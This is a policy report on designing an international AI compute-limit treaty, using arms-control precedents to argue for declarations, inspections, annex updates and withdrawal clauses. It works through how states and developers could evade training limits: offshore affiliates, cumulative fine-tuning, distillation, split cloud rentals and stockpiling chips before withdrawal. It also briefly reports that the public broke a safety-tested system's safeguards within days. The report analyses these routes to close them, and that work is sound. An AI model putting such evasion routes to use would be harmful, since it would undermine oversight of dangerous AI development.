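Iraq had accepted safeguards, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the uranium Iraq had declared there, and found it in order. Meanwhile, in other buildings on the same site and at places the inspectors never visited, thousands of people were working on a nuclear weapon. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

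A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by counting the items on the list, but they have to look for unlisted items to check completeness.

The IAEA's lack of information about Iraq was a bigger problem than the wording of Iraq's agreement. INFCIRC/153 gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, and allows special inspections beyond declared sites. In practice the agency mostly checked declared material because it had little information to justify inspecting anywhere else. The Additional Protocol, a model text that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gave it more information and easier access. The last column of the table lists requirements that an AI agreement could include.

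| Subject | INFCIRC/153 alone | Added by the Additional Protocol | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Amounts and movements of nuclear material | Uranium mines and some exempted material | Chips in groups too small for routine monitoring |
| Equipment | Equipment in declared facilities | Manufacture and export of listed items, such as centrifuge parts | Production, sale and repair of AI chips |
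| Research | Only where it uses nuclear material | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Research on training with less compute |
| Plans | New facilities | General plans for the next ten years | Planned data centres and power connections |
| Access | Agreed points in declared facilities, and special inspections | Any place on a declared site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and environmental samples from elsewhere | Every building on a data centre's site, and other addresses where records do not match |

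The wider reports help because inspectors can compare them. If a country makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant, it has to explain where the parts went. The protocol adds to the older work of counting nuclear material, which the IAEA (2014) still describes as the core of safeguards. The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. More than 140 states have one in force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt do not. An AI agreement should require the wider reporting in its main text, so that no party can accept the limits without also accepting the checks.

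Syria's case shows how long a declaration can remain incomplete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and inspectors watched its destruction. The OPCW (2026) has consistently reported that the declaration was "neither accurate nor complete", and its investigators have attributed chemical attacks to the Syrian armed forces. Syria declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

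The inspectors made real progress only after Syria's government fell in December 2024. In January 2026 they visited a military base with undeclared items, some of which the OPCW thought might count as chemical weapons. In May they found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

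### Biopreparat and the inspections nobody requests

From the early 1970s, the Soviet biological weapons programme had a civilian cover organisation called Biopreparat. It ran institutes and factories that made vaccines and other medical products, and many of these facilities also developed weapons. According to Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in a war.

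The Biological Weapons Convention did not require Biopreparat to declare anything or admit inspectors. A suspicious government could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The parties later spent years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

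The chemical negotiators had meanwhile written a much stronger rule. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the other party cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. To protect secrets, the inspected state may cover equipment or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, which the inspectors choose.

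No party had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and there has been no public sign of a request since. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory". A government that requests an inspection is publicly accusing another of cheating. It may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. Parties have preferred milder procedures, such as the OPCW's technical visits to Britain after the Novichok attack of 2018.

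The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but many governments have not made all the arrangements needed to receive inspectors. The OPCW reported that 51 of the 193 parties had not designated an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies. If inspectors have to negotiate where to land, they will lose hours they need.

### Checking AI declarations

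Inspectors can check the declarations required by Scher and colleagues' draft by matching serial numbers and rerunning part of a declared workload to see whether they get the same result. Neither check reveals an undeclared cluster, so inspectors also need access to undeclared sites.

The draft's challenge inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reverse its most important rule by requiring the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be the Council's only initial members, so only those two countries could veto inspections of themselves. The inspected party must also approve the inspectors.

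Drafters could fix this by borrowing from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which at first let each side carry out up to 20 short-notice inspections a year without anyone's approval. Those inspections covered only sites the parties had listed, but an AI agreement could allow them at any address. The draft already allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each leading power could carry out some of them without approval, inspections would become routine and a request would no longer amount to an accusation. Each country would have to accept some pointless visits.

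The draft requires access within 24 hours of the council's decision and lets officials search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. That should stop people from driving servers away, but not from deleting files. A finished training run leaves only data, unlike enrichment, which leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. The agreement should therefore require data centres to keep tamper-resistant logs of chip use, and treat missing logs as a violation in themselves.

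Informants matter more for AI than for most weapons because so much of the evidence can be erased. The draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers and their families if they report a violation in good faith. It bans dismissal and prosecution, cancels secrecy agreements that would prevent a report, and requires parties to offer asylum. Asylum is the most valuable of these protections, because a government with a secret programme will not protect the person who exposes it. Scher and colleagues considered paying informants but left it out, since governments might see payment as bribing their citizens to defect. Informants also need to reach inspectors without going through that government, so the draft has the technical body run confidential channels.

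## Provide for updates, disputes and withdrawal

A treaty can develop loopholes long after its drafters finish. Engineers invent things its lists do not mention, and governments reinterpret its wording, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty in 1985. A party can also build up everything the treaty allows and then leave. Drafters can't predict the details, but they can decide in advance who may update the rules, who settles disputes about meaning and which obligations still bind a state that withdraws.

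### Changing an annex without amending the treaty

A treaty amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a slow procedure of this kind for its main articles but a faster one for technical changes to its annexes, including the schedules of chemicals. Under Article XV, the OPCW's Executive Council has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting a proposed change. If no party objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands, and an accepted change normally binds all parties 180 days later. If a party objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

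The parties first used this fast procedure to change the schedules after the Novichok attack in Britain. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents. The Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019, but Russia, which had made its own proposal, objected. The conference adopted revised versions of both proposals in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the three countries made their proposal.

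The delay did little harm because the general purpose criterion already covered the agents. If an AI agreement's ban depended entirely on a number in an annex, the agreement would have no such protection while the parties argued about changing the number.

The Montreal Protocol goes further, because no party can opt out of an adjustment. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a listed chemical, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party about six months later, without ratification. In 1987 the protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996.

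Governments accepted this power because it is narrow. An adjustment can change the limit on a chemical that the protocol already covers, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment. An AI agreement could likewise allow adjustments to compute limits and cluster sizes, but require an amendment to restrict a new kind of activity.

### Who may tighten an AI limit

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would allow much faster changes than either convention. The Director-General of its technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and each council member, initially the United States and China, would have a veto.

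This speed would be valuable if someone published a method that cut the compute needed for training to a tenth. Ordinary progress is much slower. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, as the draft assumes, it falls by about 9 per cent in a month. The parties could account for ordinary progress by writing a schedule of yearly reductions into the annex, as the ozone negotiators did with CFCs, and voting to pause it if progress slows.

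The emergency power is a lot to give one official. If the Director-General halved the size of a covered cluster to eight H100s, anyone with a group of nine to sixteen would suddenly be in breach. The text lets the Director-General make "changes", which could mean raising a limit as well as lowering it. It does not specify whether a council member can veto a change during the 30 days, or whether the Director-General can reissue the same change on day 31.

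The veto creates the opposite problem, because the country whose laboratory discovered the new method has the most to gain from blocking the new limit. It would be better to let the official tighten limits by up to a set amount, but not loosen them, and to give owners a short period to comply. The tighter limit would last a year unless the council agreed to lift it sooner. Each power would give up some control, but it could estimate the most it could lose before it signed. Each party's criminal law should refer to the current annex, or the new limit will bind the government while its companies can ignore it.

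The draft's other members have even less say, because they may only make recommendations. Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them, so the United States and China could rewrite the treaty for everyone else. Countries such as France and India would be unlikely to join on those terms. A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's would suit them better. It would require one majority among countries that have leading AI developers and another among the rest.

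### Agreed statements and standing commissions

The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met privately at least twice a year to discuss compliance with the SALT agreements. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was digging new silos at its missile bases. Silos for missiles would have broken the freeze on launchers. The Soviet delegation said the new silos would house launch crews, and after watching the construction for several years, the Americans agreed.

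The commission could also record what a disputed phrase meant. The ABM Treaty barred both countries from testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", and the United States had complained about a Soviet air defence radar that operated during missile tests. In 1978 the commission produced an agreed statement on what counted as such a test. A written statement is much safer than relying on negotiators' memories, but if it is private, it has the same weakness as the superpowers' understanding on nuclear sharing, because a parliament can't hold its government to an interpretation it has never seen.

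The commission had no power to decide a dispute. It discussed the Krasnoyarsk radar for years without result, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar Bilateral Consultative Commission. It could change the treaty's technical protocol without ratification if the change did not affect either side's substantive rights. Russia used the commission to complain that it couldn't verify how the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted. But in November 2022 Russia called off a session days before it was due, and three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty, which had no clause allowing suspension. New START expired in February 2026. In May, a draft outcome document for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference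 included a request that both countries keep to New START's limits, but the next version dropped every reference to New START, as Elbahtimy (2026) describes in *One Day To Go*.

A commission therefore helps only governments that want the treaty to survive. Drafters can at least keep the commission from being the first part of the treaty a party abandons, by requiring inspections and data exchanges to continue when a party misses a session.

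Under the MIRI draft, a party accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. That is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer, and the shorter deadline makes sense because a training run can finish in a week. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can find a violation and call for sanctions. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. The draft could provide for independent technical experts to publish the facts, such as how much compute a run used, even when the council can't agree on a response.

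### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has an exit

Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, trace Article X to an American proposal. The United States said that the Senate would not ratify the treaty without a right to withdraw. Italy and West Germany also wanted that right because they worried that NATO might dissolve. The Soviet Union said that every sovereign state already had it, and feared that a clause might suggest otherwise. Under the resulting compromise, a party may withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", but only if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

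Without a withdrawal clause, governments could still have disputed whether a party was allowed to leave, and they could today. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no such clause generally can't withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A government that wanted to leave would argue that one of these exceptions applied.

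Article X copies most of its wording from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, including the three months' notice to all other parties. The negotiators added a requirement that the departing state notify the UN Security Council and describe the extraordinary events. Brazil objected to involving the Security Council, some of whose members might not be parties, and Romania wanted to drop the requirement to describe the events.

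Egypt wanted to let a party leave only if another party broke the treaty or a third state was supplying nuclear weapons to another. The superpowers preferred a vague phrase because it covered China, which had not joined, without naming it. As a result, the withdrawing state judges its own reasons. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review those reasons but can't block the withdrawal. They add that the negotiators gave little thought to the possibility that a state would leave when nobody had threatened it or broken the treaty.

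### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 its declaration of plutonium did not match the samples that IAEA inspectors had taken, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites. The following month North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing that demand and an American military exercise with South Korea. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

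On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It had already expelled the inspectors, and it claimed that only one day remained on the notice it had earlier suspended. Article X doesn't mention suspending a notice. The better reading is that North Korea had cancelled the first notice and needed to give another three months, since otherwise any party could serve 89 days, suspend its notice and keep the right to leave with one day's warning. Even on that reading, Article X would not have kept North Korea in the treaty beyond April.

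The parties never ruled on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. At a meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to display it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, other parties do not recognise the withdrawal as valid, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still counts North Korea among the 191 parties. The Security Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

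A non-nuclear party that lawfully withdraws from the treaty can also end most inspections the same day, because its standard safeguards agreement lasts only while it remains a party. It can keep reactors and enriched uranium that its membership helped it buy.

### Proposals to hold a leaving state to account

In resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty it committed before withdrawing, which was already the general rule under the Vienna Convention. The Council also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", and encouraged suppliers to include in their contracts a right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer withdraws. This right gives the supplier a legal claim, but a reactor that has been running for years is hard to ship back, so continued inspection is more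 practical for equipment of that size.

Governments have discussed such measures at the treaty's meetings for two decades without agreeing on a binding rule. Eleven of them listed discouraging withdrawal among their concerns in the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024). The United Nations expected the 2026 Review Conference to consider measures on withdrawal, but the conference ended on 22 May without adopting an outcome document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence about Iran. Negotiators had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The next review conference is due in 2031.

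These proposals came after the treaty was in force, when any party could block them. Drafters of a new agreement can write the same rules before any party has a reason to leave.

### When to relax an AI limit

A party may also want to leave because it thinks the limits have served their purpose. Finke (2026) compared eight sets of earlier agreements in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none specifies the conditions under which it has achieved its aim and should end. He thinks an AI agreement needs such conditions because limits on training also delay the benefits of AI.

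A good condition for lifting the limits is hard to write. The parties could wait for a long period without serious AI incidents, but safety under the limits is weak evidence of safety without them, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. The parties could instead require a model to pass a safety test, but testers can miss flaws. Finke describes one system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found such a method within five days.

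Finke therefore suggests postponing the decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. But a party that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by requiring its parties to decide by majority, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could likewise keep its limits in force until the parties agree to relax them.

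Finke also recommends that parties be able to withdraw on four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If the notice period were longer, that country could start training while the parties were still bound by the agreement. Just over a quarter of the 86 agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau had notice periods shorter than four months.

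A short notice period protects a party from outsiders, but not the other parties from the one that leaves. A departing state may already have its chips and buildings. With 100,000 H100s running at half speed and 16-bit precision, it could do 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 23 days. Four months would give the others little time to respond, and the MIRI draft requires twelve. Finke acknowledges that his argument depends on the parties being unable to predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If inspectors track chips well, the parties will know about a new data centre before it opens and can agree to respond without anyone leaving. A drafter could set the notice period at twelve months and shorten it to four if inspectors confirm that an outsider is building a site capable of exceeding the limit.

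### Clauses that survive withdrawal

The MIRI draft requires a departing state to hand over all its covered clusters and chipmaking machines to approved control, or permanently disable them, during the notice period. This would remove most of the danger, but the United States, for example, would have to give up nearly all its AI data centres to use its treaty right to withdraw. Few governments would sign that, and one that did might cheat rather than leave openly. The draft also has no specific rule on model weights that the state keeps.

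A narrower clause might read:

> 1. A party that withdraws shall give twelve months' notice, with its reasons, and admit inspectors throughout. If it suspends or cancels the notice, it shall begin a new twelve-month period before leaving. Time during which it obstructs inspectors does not count toward the notice period.
> 2. A state that withdraws remains responsible for its earlier breaches.
> 3. It shall return or disable restricted chips and chipmaking machines that it obtained from other parties, or keep them under inspection.
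> 4. It shall not publish or transfer restricted weights that it held as a party, or use them outside inspected sites.
> 5. It shall preserve its logs of chip use and admit inspectors for as long as it holds any equipment or weights covered by paragraphs 3 and 4.

States can agree to obligations that outlast withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal releases a state from its future obligations "unless the treaty otherwise provides". The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a country leaves, and investors brought claims against Italy after its withdrawal took effect in 2016. A duty to accept inspections would be harder to enforce, because arbitrators can order a government to pay damages but nobody can make it admit inspectors.

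| What the state keeps | What puts pressure on it | Where the pressure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | Suppliers stop selling replacements, spare parts and software updates | The chips go on working for several years |
| Chips it made itself | Other parties stop supplying materials and chipmaking machines | The clause doesn't cover these chips, and a country with its own industry can make more |
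| Restricted weights | Other parties ban their companies from hosting the model or selling access to it | Nobody can count the copies |
| Logs and access to sites | Other parties treat a refusal as a sign of forbidden training, and may impose sanctions | The state may accept the cost, as North Korea did |

The Security Council could make these duties binding and punish a state that ignored them, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. The main deterrent to either of them leaving would be that the other would leave too.

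Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that their draft doesn't adopt. Each power could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently shut them down, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several parties regularly renew a licence. Licences are more useful because a state that left would lose the use of its chips without anyone entering its territory. But foreign governments could also threaten a country's hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute by refusing to renew, and a hacker might find a way to do the same. The parties could reduce that danger by requiring several of them to agree before a licence lapses, and by requiring licences only for chips in large clusters. Licences wouldn't restrict chips that a country designed for itself after leaving.

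## Test a draft agreement on compute and weights against evasion

Two of the draft treaties researchers have published are complete enough to compare clause by clause. Miotti (2023) set out the older one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. The other is the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, and MIRI's shorter *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limits.

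| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Any states that ratify; two are enough to bring it into force | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| What it counts | 32-bit operations "required to develop" a system; ban above 10<sup>24</sup>, regulation above 10<sup>21</sup> | Operations in each training run; ban above 10<sup>24</sup>, monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> |
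| Private persons | Parties must prohibit "civilian or military" development | Parties must not permit excess training by "any entity within its jurisdiction" |
| Non-parties | No rule on supplying them | Presumption against selling them chips; unclear on renting |
| Weights | Ban on "transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit | No rule on transferring or publishing them |
| Updating | Yearly conference, and later an agency that the parties have still to create | Technical body changes the numbers; the United States and China can each veto |
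| Exit | Six months' notice; no rule on chips or models | Twelve months' notice; the state gives up or disables its large clusters; no rule on weights |

Miotti's draft has a serious flaw in its definition of FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations". Developers now do most training arithmetic at 16 or 8 bits, so they could train a very large model and report few of the operations that the treaty limits. The draft is strict about systems that do exceed the limit, banning their use as well as their development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, twenty times the limit. If the treaty counted operations at every precision, GPT-4 would have been illegal to use in the year OpenAI released it.

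Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals that limit training compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both ban it above 10<sup>27</sup> and require a licence above 10<sup>25</sup>. Koopmanschap and Barten compare how these proposals would detect and prevent violations, but not how parties would amend or leave them.

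The Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten's group, also proposes a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold could continue under close oversight until a network of government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable and ordered a pause. The treaty would ideally cover public and private developers, including military ones.

### Eight illustrative clauses

The clauses below are this report's illustration, and no government or published draft has proposed them in this form. The limit of 10<sup>25</sup> is there to make the arithmetic concrete. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models above that limit by 2025.

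> 1. A restricted model is one whose training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training compute means all integer and floating-point operations, at any precision, that anyone has used to train the model or any earlier model whose weights it incorporates, or to generate or grade data for it.
> 2. The total is multiplied by ten if the developer knows, or has good reason to suspect, that a restricted model, released or not, produced much of the training data. A model with an ability listed in Annex A is restricted whatever its total.
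> 3. No party shall train a restricted model. Each party shall prohibit and prevent such training by anyone in its territory, and by its nationals, residents and companies anywhere. Whoever directs a training run, or is entitled to the resulting weights, counts as training the model.
> 4. No party shall transfer or publish the weights of a restricted model, or help anyone to obtain them. Each party shall make these acts crimes for anyone in its territory and for its nationals anywhere, and shall ensure that holders protect the weights to the standard in Annex B.
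> 5. Each party shall ensure that nobody in its territory uses more than 100 H100-equivalents, counted across all sites and providers, outside inspected facilities. No party shall allow anyone to sell, lend or rent more than that number to a person in a non-party, unless inspectors have access to all large data centres there.
> 6. A training run may exceed the limit only for a purpose in Annex C, up to the compute stated there, after 60 days' notice and with inspectors present.
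> 7. The technical body may lower any number in clauses 1 and 5 by up to half for one year. Any other change to these numbers needs a majority of the parties with leading developers and a majority of the rest.
> 8. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice. Before it leaves, it shall return or disable the chips it obtained from other parties, or place them under lasting inspection. Clause 4 continues to bind it.

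### Six attempts to get around them

An American developer wants to train a model that needs 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It sets up a **foreign affiliate** in a country outside the agreement, and the affiliate buys chips locally and follows instructions from California to train the model. The words "companies anywhere" make the United States responsible because the American parent directs the run, which is the test of control from "Make governments answer for companies and individuals".

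Under the MIRI draft, the United States could argue that a foreign company on foreign soil is not an "entity within its jurisdiction". The draft's article on research addresses a similar problem by forbidding parties to assist prohibited work through "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising" and other means. In their notes, Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. But the draft's article on training has no such list.

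The illustrative clause is too harsh on a hospital that orders a diagnostic model and doesn't know that its contractor exceeded the limit, since the hospital is "entitled to the resulting weights". Criminal penalties should apply only to customers who knew of the breach or had good reason to suspect it. The clause is also too narrow, because the American parent can sell the foreign company, keep only an option to buy the weights later, and argue that it is not yet entitled to them. The clause should say "is or may become entitled".

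**Successive post-training runs.** A developer starts with a model trained on 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and improves it in rounds of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each. The total is 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three rounds, and the fourth takes it to 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the limit. The words "all" and "anyone has used" make every round count, even if a different company does each one. This is the cumulative counting described in "Set numerical limits and count training compute".

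The rule has an unwelcome effect on models that were already above the limit when the agreement took effect. Any further training of such a model counts as training a restricted model, so a hospital that adapts one to its own records with a tiny run breaks the rule, just as a laboratory that builds a new one does. The MIRI draft avoids this by allowing runs of up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on existing models. The illustrative clauses need a similar allowance, but one that limits the total further training compute for each model instead of the compute for each run.

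They also don't make clear how to count the compute used for merged models. Suppose two teams each take a copy of the original model, add 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and then average their weights. The total is 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> if the original training counts once, which makes the merged model legal, but 1.76 × 10<sup>25</sup> if it counts once for each copy, which makes the model restricted. The drafters should state that each operation counts once.

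**Distilling an undeployed model.** Before the agreement, a company trained a model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and never released it. The company now uses 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to generate answers from this model and 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train a smaller one on them. The total of 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> counts ten times, so the smaller model is restricted. Without the words "released or not", the company could argue that a model nobody outside the company has used doesn't count as a source.

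The MIRI draft would ban the smaller model's training run because it exceeds 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But the draft doesn't count the larger model's contribution, so a run half that size would need only approval. Inspectors who saw the training data could recognise the generated answers and refuse approval. This check works better than a multiplier if the inspectors are competent and the draft's list of approved techniques excludes distillation from restricted models.

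The multiplier would also restrict a translation tool trained in the same way, though the tool might be harmless. Only the ability test in Annex A could restrict a student model with a total just below 10<sup>24</sup>. More seriously, none of the eight clauses requires the company to declare the larger model, so inspectors may not know it exists. The parties should have to register all restricted models in their territory on the day the agreement takes effect.

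**Renting chips from a party.** A company in a country outside the agreement rents 90 H100s from each of ten providers in a member country. Each group of 90 would need about three and a half years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at half speed and 8-bit precision, but all 900 together would need 130 days. The terms "counted across all sites and providers" and "rent" cover this arrangement, so the providers must refuse unless inspectors have access to the large data centres in the company's own country.

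Readers of the MIRI draft, including governments, could reach opposite conclusions about whether it bars this customer. Article I says that only parties may "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence "if unsupervised", and that non-parties "are denied such access". A remote customer arguably operates the chips. But inspectors supervise chips in declared facilities, so the ban may not apply to those chips, and the notes on Article VI say that the article does not by itself prevent remote access. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless list the draft as one that restricts cloud access for non-parties.

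The illustrative clause would deny a university 200 chips for climate research if its government refused inspections for unrelated reasons. An exception for named, supervised projects would help. Taiwan could qualify without joining the agreement. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but as Scher and colleagues point out, the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. The clause doesn't address customers who pay a provider to train a model for them instead of renting chips. The provider can do this as long as the total stays below the limit.

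**An employee publishes the weights.** Clause 4 requires the government to make this a crime. The government breaches the agreement if it has not passed such a law or has let the developer ignore the security standard. If it has passed the law and enforced the standard, it is not in breach, even though the weights are public. Under the MIRI draft, it would have had no specific duty to prevent the publication.

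Copying a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, so a duty to report losses, as in "Control model weights and other things that can be copied", comes too late to prevent publication. At ten megabits a second, it takes more than nine days. The security annex could cap the speed of every connection out of the rooms where developers store restricted weights, which would give guards time to notice the copying.

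The words "help anyone to obtain them" are too broad, because they would criminalize an employee who discovered a secret model and gave inspectors a copy as proof. The MIRI draft protects people who give information to "the coalition or a Party" in good faith, and the illustrative clause should exempt them too. The clause also needs a list of restricted models that were already public when the agreement began, because prosecuting people for sharing those would achieve nothing.

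**Accumulating chips and leaving.** A party builds 500,000 H100-equivalents in its own factories, gives twelve months' notice and leaves. Clause 8 covers only "chips it obtained from other parties", so the party keeps them all. At half speed and 8-bit precision, they would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in less than six hours. Whether the notice period is six months or twelve hardly matters by comparison.

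Clause 8 would also make a small country surrender the imported chips that run its hospitals' software or open them to inspection, even if it left the agreement because a larger party had cheated. The clause is therefore strictest for the countries least able to exploit their departure.

Limiting how many AI chips parties can accumulate would work better than making withdrawal from the agreement harder. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its Executive Council cap yearly chip production, so that parties can replace old chips but not stockpile new ones. The cap is optional, and the United States and China would both have to agree to it. An agreement should set the cap from the start, before either country has a surplus to protect.

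Under their draft, a state that has left also "remains subject to Protective Actions", which can include military strikes on data centres. The remaining parties can promise one another not to retaliate for such a strike, but they can't remove the departed state's rights under the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties. The Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would accept that a training run is an armed attack.

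### Would tighter wording drive governments away?

Governments that expect to gain from a loophole will resist closing it, and even honest ones may fear breaking a strict rule by accident. A reader commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory's proposal compared AI to climate negotiations, where the largest polluters have resisted costs they consider disproportionate. The leading AI powers likewise have the most to give up. Some of the eight clauses would certainly deter some governments from signing, above all the inspections required for renting and the duties that continue after a country withdraws.

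But negotiators can make an agreement easier to accept without loosening its definitions. If a government thinks 10<sup>25</sup> is too low, it can argue for 10<sup>27</sup>, as two of the published proposals do. A high limit that counts all training is better than a low one that developers can avoid by splitting a run in two, because at least everyone knows what the high limit prohibits.

Governments can also start with smaller steps. MIRI suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for attacks such as those on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips. They would later notify each other of major training runs, then test verification methods, and only then agree on limits. This seems more realistic than signing the full draft at once, but it would take longer, and companies would go on training models and publishing weights at every stage.

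### The 9M729 and the determined violator

A well-written clause won't stop a government that has decided to cheat. One example is the 9M729, the Russian cruise missile at the centre of the dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American officials raised their suspicions with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014, but did not name the missile until 2017. Russia denied any violation and complained that the accusation was too vague to answer.

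The treaty let a country test cruise missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said he believed Russia had used this rule to develop the 9M729. Russia, he said, tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, the treaty's lower limit, and then from a mobile launcher to less than that. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of prohibited range.

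In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military officers the launch canister of its 9M729 missile to support its claim that the missile's range was 480 km. Nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty that August. In 2025 Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km.

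If Coats was right, the ban was clear enough, because the treaty judged a cruise missile by how far it could fly. The weak points were the exception for fixed launchers and the lack of inspections. Requiring parties to announce each fixed-launcher test, identify the missile and share its flight data would have made the later mobile launches much harder to explain. This requirement probably wouldn't have stopped Russia, but it could have exposed the violation years earlier. The clear limit had some value, since NATO's members jointly endorsed the American accusation in December 2018.

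An AI agreement would face the same problem with less physical evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with 100,000 H100s, which could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 28 hours. The wording of an agreement can't prevent that, but it can deny the violator a respectable excuse, for example by adding the compute from a medical run allowed under an exception to the compute from a later run on the same weights. It can also give inspectors the right to request the records that would expose the lie.

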